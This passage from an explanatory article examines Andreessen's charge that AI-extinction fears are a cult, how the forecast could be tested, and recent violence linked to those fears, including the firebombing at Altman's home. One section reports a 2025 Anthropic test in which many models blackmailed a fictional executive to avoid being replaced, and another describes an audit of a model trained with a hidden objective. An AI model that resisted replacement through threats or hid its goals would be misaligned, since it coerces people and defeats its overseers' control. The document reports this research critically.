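All of this concerns a social circle whose members shared friends, houses and jobs. Hinton and Bengio, who both signed the May 2023 statement, made their careers in university departments in Toronto and Montreal. They helped invent modern neural networks and didn't need Yudkowsky's forum to learn about them. Other signatories run competing companies. The signatories agree that the risk is serious but disagree about nearly everything else, and no leader could expel any of them for disagreeing.

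A private equity investor made much the same objection in a reply to Andreessen on LessWrong. He was extremely optimistic about AI's benefits, but thought it absurd to call people a cult when they held opposite views on life and ethics and agreed only about the danger of AI. An Effective Altruism Forum user posted a complaint about Andreessen's treatment of millenarianism and asked for good counterarguments. The post received two comments, one from a person who thought the risks of AI were overblown.

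Andreessen does have a point about influence. Yudkowsky's ideas reached many people who never met him, and some of the field's vocabulary and funding came from his circle. But a person can accept his arguments without joining that circle.

### Motives and arguments

Even if the whole field were a cult, its members could still be right about AI, because a belief held for bad reasons can be true. In *AI #15*, Mowshowitz reports that Paul Crowley suggested the word "Bulverism" to the journalist Matthew Yglesias to describe Andreessen's method. C. S. Lewis invented the word for the habit of answering an argument by speculating about why someone would make it. Jacobs, who does not expect AI to cause extinction, similarly summarized Andreessen's passage as a claim that anyone with reservations about AI is hysterical, venal, in a cult, or "maybe all three".

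A reader defended Andreessen in a comment on Dwarkesh Patel's reply to the essay. The reader wrote that there is no use debating a religious cult, so one can only warn people away and hope that the members gradually leave. Another reader answered that Andreessen would still have to show why AI won't kill us.

Mowshowitz had written a detailed rebuttal and then deleted it. He respected Andreessen and found the arguments "remarkably and puzzlingly poor given the author", so he decided instead to explain why Andreessen had made them. He soon published his theory that Andreessen believes the public cannot handle distinctions. On this view, any warning about AI adds to support for obstructing technology in general, from housing to nuclear power, and the only useful response is to cheer for progress as loudly as possible. This theory is generous to Andreessen, but it too is a guess about motives.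 Mowshowitz sympathized with the position he described, as he would loosen restrictions almost everywhere outside AI.

Motives matter when people ask to be believed on their authority. The May statement gave a list of names and no argument, so it was reasonable to ask what the signatories stood to gain. Andreessen's claim that safety researchers are "paid to be doomers" raises a fair question, but his own evidence counts against the claim. Taylor had an offer from Google and took a pay cut to join MIRI. Mowshowitz relays a claim by a pseudonymous writer, Janus, that only about 300 people were working on existential risk from AI and that all of them would rather be doing something else, such as making a lot of money in technology or finance. Nobody can know that about all 300, but those with technical training could probably have earned more elsewhere.

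Andreessen's financial stake in the question is much larger than a researcher's salary. a16z's page for his April 2026 podcast lists investment announcements under his name for TypeSafe AI and for Cognition, which makes AI coding agents. That does not show that he is insincere, since he may fund AI companies because he already thought AI was safe, just as Taylor joined MIRI because she already thought AI safety mattered. Not all investors agree with him. *Savoring the AI Meal Without Being Eaten*, a reply from the venture capital firm Point Nine, objects that he psychoanalyzes people who voice concerns "instead of addressing the issue at hand".

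### What would prove the fear wrong?

Andreessen's demands for a testable hypothesis and a way to recognize the danger zone are better than his charge that AI doomers are a cult. In June 2023, many of those who feared extinction had no good answer ready. Crowley had asked people what a blog post or video would have to contain to convince them that an AI now had agency, and Mowshowitz thought almost all the replies were quite poor.

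One of Andreessen's defenders put the challenge more sharply in the comments on Patel's reply, writing that nuclear bombs and viruses demonstrably exist, whereas an AI that escapes control is something people have imagined. The defender added that governments don't restrict the laser industry in case somebody builds a beam that eats through the Earth's core. An opponent answered that governments would consider it if most leading experts thought such a beam was likely. That is true, but it leaves open whether the experts have good reasons.

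Human extinction could happen only once, so nobody can test by experiment whether AI will cause it. This is just as much a problem for someone who is sure it won't. *AI #15* quotes a rule from Amanda Askell, a philosopher at Anthropic, that people can leave the whole burden of proof to the other side only if they aren't trying to convince that side of anything. Andreessen was trying to convince governments that the fear is baseless, so by her rule some of the burden is his.

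The forecast becomes easier to test when it is broken into claims that can fail separately:

- *AI will soon outdo people at nearly all mental work.* Under Patel's reply, a reader who accepted the label "AI doomer" gave even odds of artificial general intelligence by 2027. A long stall in progress would count against forecasts like that.
- *Training can give a system aims that its makers did not choose.* Researchers can look for this in existing systems. If they kept finding less of it as systems grew more capable, the fear would weaken.
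- *Developers will be unable to detect such aims.* In a 2025 exercise at Anthropic, researchers trained a model to have a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded, which is modestly good news.
- *A system far more capable than people would defeat every safeguard.* Nobody can test this safely in advance, and here Andreessen's complaint stands.

AI companies have also tried to define where the danger zone begins. Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, three months after Andreessen's essay, and OpenAI released its Preparedness Framework that December. Both list dangerous capabilities to test for and the precautions to take if tests find them. The companies set these thresholds themselves and can change them, but the thresholds are at least an answer to Andreessen's question.

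### "AI doesn't want"

Jacobs noticed that Andreessen says AI has no goals a few pages after calling it "infinitely patient" and "infinitely compassionate". People can lose control of something even if it has no goals. In *Contra Marc Andreessen on AI*, Patel (2023), who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, called the idea that people completely control whatever they build "obviously false", and said a hacker like Andreessen should know that. Patel pointed out that the people who built the Chernobyl nuclear plant did not want it to melt down.

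However, people who fear extinction expect AI to work against its operators, which a reactor does not do. In an article for Time, Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, had already answered Andreessen's argument from evolution. He argued that natural selection doesn't require living things, and that competition among AIs could favor selfish behavior and self-preservation without anybody intending it.

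Experiments now provide evidence on the question. In 2025 Anthropic tested models from several companies by putting them in charge of a fictional firm's email. In one scenario, the emails showed that an executive was about to have the model replaced and was having an affair. Many models threatened to expose him. Telling the models not to do such things made the blackmail less common but did not eliminate it.

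Andreessen may be right that doomer writing in the training data caused the behavior. But that would mean code that supposedly has no goals can learn from its training to resist being replaced, against its makers' wishes. The executive would be no better off because the idea came from LessWrong. The behavior is also close to what Andreessen told Thompson would alarm him.

The experiment is weaker evidence of an extinction risk. The researchers invented the firm and deliberately left the models few other ways to avoid replacement. The results do not show that the models feel anything or keep an aim from one conversation to the next. A system that can write a threatening email may also be far from able to overpower the people who run it.

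## Has fear of AI extinction led to violence?

Fear of extinction from AI was probably a motive in one attack, the firebombing of Sam Altman's home in April 2026, although the man charged has pleaded not guilty and his lawyers say he was psychotic. It also seems to have motivated a threat against OpenAI's staff in November 2025. The Zizians, who often come up in the same arguments, are a poorer example because the people they allegedly killed had nothing to do with AI.

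### The Zizians

The Zizians are followers of Jack LaSota, a computer scientist who blogged as "Ziz" about veganism, gender identity and AI. Most are computer scientists who met online and shared anarchist beliefs, according to WHYY's *Woman with ties to cultlike group appears in court*. A later report, WHYY's *A year after border agent's killing, 7 Zizians fight criminal charges* (2026), connects them with six deaths:

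| When and where | Who died | Who faces charges |
|---|---|---|
| 2022, California | Emma Borhanian, a member, during an attack on the landlord Curtis Lind | Suri Dao and Alexander Leatham, over the attack |
| December 2022, Pennsylvania | Richard and Rita Zajko | Their daughter Michelle Zajko, a member, who has denied any role |
| January 2025, California | Curtis Lind | Maximilian Snyder |
| January 2025, Vermont | David Maland, a Border Patrol agent, and Felix Bauckholt, a member, in a shootout at a traffic stop | Teresa Youngblut, who has pleaded not guilty to murder |

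Zajko was charged in June 2026, and the prosecutor does not believe she acted alone, Ramer reported in *A member of the cultlike Zizians group is charged in the killings*. Prosecutors in Vermont want the death penalty for Youngblut, according to The Independent. LaSota faces state gun and drug charges in Maryland and a federal charge of being an armed fugitive. A judge in the federal case ordered an evaluation of LaSota's mental competence, the Associated Press reported. In November, Fenton (2026) reported in *Alleged Zizian cult leader will represent self in Maryland federal prosecution* that she would represent herself.

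LaSota came out of the rationalist community and wrote about AI, but she had turned against the community's institutions years before the killings. Authorities say she faked her own death to escape charges over a 2019 protest against CFAR, MIRI's sister group. The later violence involved a landlord, a member's parents and a traffic stop. It is evidence that a rationalist splinter group became dangerous, but little evidence that fear of AI was the cause.

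### The threat to OpenAI's offices

In November 2025 OpenAI told employees at its San Francisco headquarters to shelter in place. *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that callers had told police Sam Kirchner, 27, was threatening to go to several of the company's offices and "murder people". No attack followed. Kirchner disappeared and was still missing in mid-April 2026, and Goldman reports no charge against him over the threat.

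Kirchner had a closer tie to an activist group than anyone else in these cases. He and Guido Reichstadter founded Stop AI in 2024. Both had been involved in PauseAI, but Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, says she "kicked them out" because they wanted to break the law in their protests. Stop AI practices civil disobedience but has a rule against violence. Shortly before the lockdown, Kirchner allegedly assaulted Matthew Hall, one of the group's leaders, during an argument in which Kirchner reportedly suggested giving up nonviolence.

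Fear of extinction is the obvious explanation for the threat, since Stop AI's founders believed that OpenAI was on course to kill everyone. But the person allegedly hurt was a fellow activist.

### The firebomb at Altman's home

*Criminal Complaint* (Villalobos, 2026) contains an FBI agent's sworn account of the Altman attack. She writes that at 3:37 a.m. on 10 April 2026, Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, threw a lit Molotov cocktail at two neighboring houses that Altman owns, setting fire to the top of a driveway gate. At about 5 a.m., by her account, he hit the glass doors of OpenAI's headquarters with a chair and said he had come to burn the building down and kill anyone inside. Police arrested him there with incendiary devices and a jug of kerosene, and nobody was hurt.

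He was also carrying a document in three parts:

- "Your Last Warning" stated that he had killed or tried to kill Altman, and listed the names and apparent addresses of AI executives, board members and investors. He wrote that if he was going to urge others to kill, he had to "lead by example".
- "Some more words on the matter of our impending extinction" discussed the danger of AI to humanity.
- A letter to Altman told him that, if he survived, he should take it as a divine sign to redeem himself.

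State prosecutors have brought eight charges against Moreno-Gama, including two of attempted murder, and he pleaded not guilty on 5 May. A judge then refused to release him before trial, Courthouse News reported in *Suspect accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's home*. He also faces two federal charges: attempted destruction of property by explosives, which carries five to twenty years in prison, and possession of an unregistered firearm, a category that includes firebombs under federal law. The U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, also said in *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026) that it would treat the attacks as domestic terrorism if the evidence showed that he meant to change public policy or coerce officials.

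His public defenders say he had no criminal record, began seeing a psychiatrist in February and was in acute psychosis on the night of the attack. Prosecutors reply that he planned it for weeks, buying a gun and driving from Texas. In July the court heard that his diagnosis could qualify him for diversion, which replaces prosecution with treatment. The defense was not pursuing diversion at the time, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026), and a judge set the preliminary hearing for 19 August.

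Both sides could be right, since a psychotic person can make plans. If he wrote the document, he feared extinction and gave that as his reason. The psychiatrists would have to judge how far the illness turned a fear that many people live with into a plan to kill someone.

### Attacks with other motives

On 6 April 2026, four days before the Altman attack, someone fired 13 rounds into the front door of Indianapolis city councilman Ron Gibson's home while his eight-year-old son was inside. A note at the scene read "No Data Centers" and did not mention extinction. People oppose data centers because of electricity prices, water, noise and land, and can do so without having any view on superintelligence.

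Altman may also have been attacked a second time within days. Mowshowitz, in *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable*, wrote of "potentially two in quick succession", which leaves the motive for the second attack open. People are angry at AI companies for many reasons, so the number of attacks on them is weak evidence about any one reason.

### Garry Tan's charge

Some Silicon Valley figures immediately blamed AI's critics for the firebombing, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported in *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash* (2026). Garry Tan, who heads the startup accelerator Y Combinator, made the fullest case. His *From AI Doomerism to Molotov Cocktail* calls the firebombing, the Indianapolis shooting and the OpenAI lockdown the "predictable endpoints of a specific ideology". In his account, writers such as Yudkowsky told the public that everyone would die, donors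 spent more than a billion dollars spreading the message, and newspapers printed it because it drew readers. Tan writes that a 20-year-old then "pulled the lever" in what looked like a trolley problem, with one life weighed against all of humanity.

Tan's argument improves on Andreessen's 2023 claim that cults tend toward violence, because Tan cites incidents and proposes how ideas could have led to them. But one of his three incidents has no apparent connection to the ideology, and it is doubtful that Moreno-Gama was an insider, as Tan assumes.

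Tan calls him a PauseAI member who "held six community roles" and was not a lone wolf. PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) describes a much weaker connection, saying that he joined its public server on the chat platform Discord about two years earlier and posted 34 messages. The group told The Decoder that he had no other involvement (*Man who firebombed Sam Altman's home*, 2026). Elmore says he never had an official role.

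These accounts may not conflict. On Discord, a "role" is a label on a user's account, and many servers let people choose their own labels to show where they live or what interests them. Tan does not list the six roles. The complaint mentions no safety group, though Villalobos included only what she needed to justify an arrest. *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that in June police were looking for a young woman who had phoned his hotel to ask for a late checkout, and thought she might be a co-conspirator. He may have had help, but nobody has connected her with PauseAI.

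Tan's claims about what Moreno-Gama read and wrote are better supported. Moreno-Gama recommended Yudkowsky and Soares's book on PauseAI's server and published a post calling extinction "nearly certain". In December 2025 he told the server that "it's time to actually act". PauseAI says none of his messages explicitly called for violence, and on a protest group's server the December message could have meant lawful activism, such as writing to a senator. He spoke more openly about violence elsewhere. KRDO reported that he talked to the hosts of a podcast about "Luigi-ing tech CEOs", a reference to Luigi Mangione, who is accused of killing the head of UnitedHealthcare. He also joined Stop AI's forum and asked whether speaking about violence would get him banned. The group says it answered with a firm yes, and he stopped posting.

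Tan also accuses PauseAI's moderators of deleting another user's post warning of violent rhetoric. If they did, that was a serious failure. The most damaging quotation in his essay is from a spokesman for the Center for AI Safety, who he says told people on camera to "walk to the labs across the country and burn them down". Taken at face value, that is a call for unlawful violence, unlike anything Yudkowsky wrote in Time. But one spokesman's remark cannot show what the whole field wants.

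The organizations condemned the attack at once. PauseAI called violence against anyone "antithetical to everything we stand for", and the Future of Life Institute, in *FLI CEO's statement on the attack against Sam Altman's home* (2026), called the attack "utterly indefensible". Stop AI said it had removed both of its founders in 2025 and that its present leaders were committed to nonviolence. Condemning an attack afterward is easy. PauseAI's expulsion of Kirchner and Reichstadter is better evidence that it opposes violence, because the group did it before facing public scrutiny and lost two of its most energetic activists.

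### Does the belief imply violence?

Another April 2026 essay was titled "The Rational Conclusion of Doomerism Is Violence". As a claim about logic, this goes further than Tan's, since it would apply even to people in perfect health. People often use it to argue against the fear itself: those who really expected extinction would be violent, they are not, and so they don't really expect it. A LessWrong post, *If you really believed X, you would do violence about it*, describes this argument as infuriating, because its writer believes in the risk and is not violent. The post grants that the reaction makes some sense, since ideas that incite drastic acts are dangerous and people are right to be wary of them.

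In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky argues that violence by individuals would not prevent extinction. He says a ban has to work everywhere, because a superintelligence built in Iceland would kill people in California just as surely as one built there. If Demis Hassabis tried to close Google DeepMind, its owners would replace him, and if one company collapsed, its rivals would buy the chips it would have bought. Stopping five percent of AI research would delay everyone's death slightly rather than save five percent of humanity. He compares a would-be attacker to a parent who kills puppies to cure a child's cancer, which doesn't work however desperate the parent is.

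A critic in one online debate replied that anyone certain of doom should try any action with a chance of success above zero. The critic overlooked that an action could make things worse. Someone who thinks only a treaty can save humanity has a strong reason to avoid anything that makes the treaty's supporters look like murderers.

Yudkowsky's argument is weaker against intimidation. An attacker who accepts that Altman can be replaced may still hope to frighten the next executive, and a document called "Your Last Warning" with a list of addresses suggests that kind of thinking. Readers of the essay raised this point. One also objected that "doesn't help at all" is a stronger claim than "helps less than peaceful methods", and that people tempted by violence would notice the difference. A few months' delay might matter to someone who hoped to use the time to negotiate. Still, a campaign of terror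 would have to frighten researchers in every country with chips, including researchers whose governments could put them under guard.

### Is the restraint only tactical?

A journalist asked Yudkowsky why, given his beliefs about AI, he wasn't attacking data centers. He asked in reply whether a headline saying he had done so would make anyone think AI had been stopped. Tan points out that this is not the same as saying violence is wrong, and concludes that Yudkowsky's restraint is "strategic, not moral".

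It is a fair reading of that one answer. When others asked on Twitter whether terrorism would be worthwhile if it did work, Yudkowsky denied having said so and linked to his 2008 essay "Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)". In it he argues that evolution shaped people to seize power while sincerely believing they do it for the good of the tribe. He says a person who concludes that a terrible act would benefit everyone should therefore suspect the reasoning, because a mind running on "corrupted hardware" would reach that conclusion whether or not it was true. In his view, it is safest to follow the rule against such acts even when breaking it seems certain to do good.

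So his restraint does not depend on estimating each time whether violence would be worthwhile. A tactician would change course if convinced that an attack would succeed, but the rule is meant for exactly that situation. The rule is still justified by its consequences, though, and the essay allows that a mind without human failings might not need it. A reader who thinks that Altman simply has a right not to be burned in his bed will find this justification incomplete.

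Others in the AI safety community felt the same. Mowshowitz wrote that violence "would be immoral even if it were effective". Some said that trying to murder Altman was evil for the usual reasons, but that saying so would hardly persuade someone already considering it, while an argument that it would fail might. One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay was uneasy with long explanations of why terrorism doesn't work and felt that a loud statement that it is wrong was needed instead. Another asked whether any moral principle makes violence by private people always wrong, a hard question for anyone who admires the American Revolution.

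### What research says about violent protest

Yudkowsky also claims that nonviolent movements succeed more often than violent ones. The best-known evidence is *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), by Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan. They compared 323 campaigns from 1900 to 2006, most of which sought to overthrow a government or end an occupation. About 53 percent of the nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with 26 percent of the violent ones. But movements may turn to violence when their prospects are already bad, which would make violence look less effective than it is.

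Experiments avoid that problem. In 2021 Orazani and colleagues published a meta-analysis, a pooling of earlier results, of experiments in which people read news reports about real or invented protests and then rated the protesters' cause. The effects are in standard deviations:

| Kind of protest | Effect on support for the cause | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| Nonviolent | +0.25 (p < .00001) | A small but clear gain |
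| Violent | −0.04 (95% interval −0.19 to 0.12; p = .65) | No detectable effect either way |

The experiments therefore show that violence fails to win the support that peaceful protest wins, not that it backfires. Omar Wasow's 2020 study of Black-led protests in the 1960s is stronger evidence of a backlash. He estimated that violent protests moved between 1.5 and 7.9 percent of white voters toward the Republicans in 1968, while counties near nonviolent protests became more Democratic. But Ryan Enos and colleagues found in 2019 that the 1992 Los Angeles riot increased local support for spending on public schools.

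A radical fringe can also help a movement's moderates by making them look reasonable. Brent Simpson and colleagues found this in experiments in 2022, when one faction of a movement used radical tactics and another did not. PauseAI would benefit only if the public distinguished it from a man with a firebomb, and Tan's essay discourages people from making that distinction.

None of these studies is about one person trying to kill an executive. A critic of this research pointed out on LessWrong that opinion experiments also don't measure fear, and suspected that journals are reluctant to publish papers finding that violence works. Max Abrahms's 2006 study of 28 terrorist groups comes somewhat closer. The groups achieved their stated policy goals only 7 percent of the time, and those that mainly attacked civilians did worst.

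### Do stark warnings raise the risk?

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who writes the newsletter AI Panic, told Goldman that apocalyptic rhetoric can radicalize young, anxious people "even without explicit calls for violence". This is plausible, since Moreno-Gama could hardly have written about "our impending extinction" in those terms if nobody had warned of it. Anti-abortion activism is a precedent. Most people who call abortion murder have never hurt anyone, yet attacks on abortion clinics and doctors have killed at least eleven people in the United States since 1993.

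But that doesn't show that violence is a "predictable endpoint". Yudkowsky has issued warnings for two decades and millions of people have now heard them, so if violence were the normal result, there should be far more of it. Its rarity doesn't show that the warnings are harmless, though, because they could double a tiny risk and it would still be tiny. Delusions also tend to take their content from whatever people are talking about at the time. Without AI, a young man becoming psychotic in early 2026 might have fixed on another enemy, or might have stayed at home.

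Several kinds of evidence would help:

- *The trial.* Medical records and messages could show whether Moreno-Gama's fear of AI came before his illness, and whether he took any particular text as permission.
- *Threats over time.* If threats that mention extinction rise after prominent warnings, while those about jobs or data centers do not, that would support Weiss-Blatt.
- *Experiments.* Researchers could give people a stark forecast, with or without a plain statement that violence is wrong and would fail, and then ask what they think of an attack. In a 2014 study, the political scientist Nathan Kalmoe found that mildly violent metaphors in political speech raised support for political violence mainly among people with aggressive personalities. An average over all readers might therefore miss the few who matter.

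A clear link between the warnings and violence would be a reason to word the warnings carefully and to state the case against violence alongside them, but it would not make them false or settle whether to stop giving them. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, thinks that ignoring people's concerns is also dangerous. He told Goldman that the Luddites turned to violence after nobody listened to them.

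Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, also thinks protest groups reduce the danger by giving frightened people "something other than violence to do". Moreno-Gama's visit to her group's forum is consistent with either view, because the rule against violent talk worked as intended but he left with the idea of violence still in mind.
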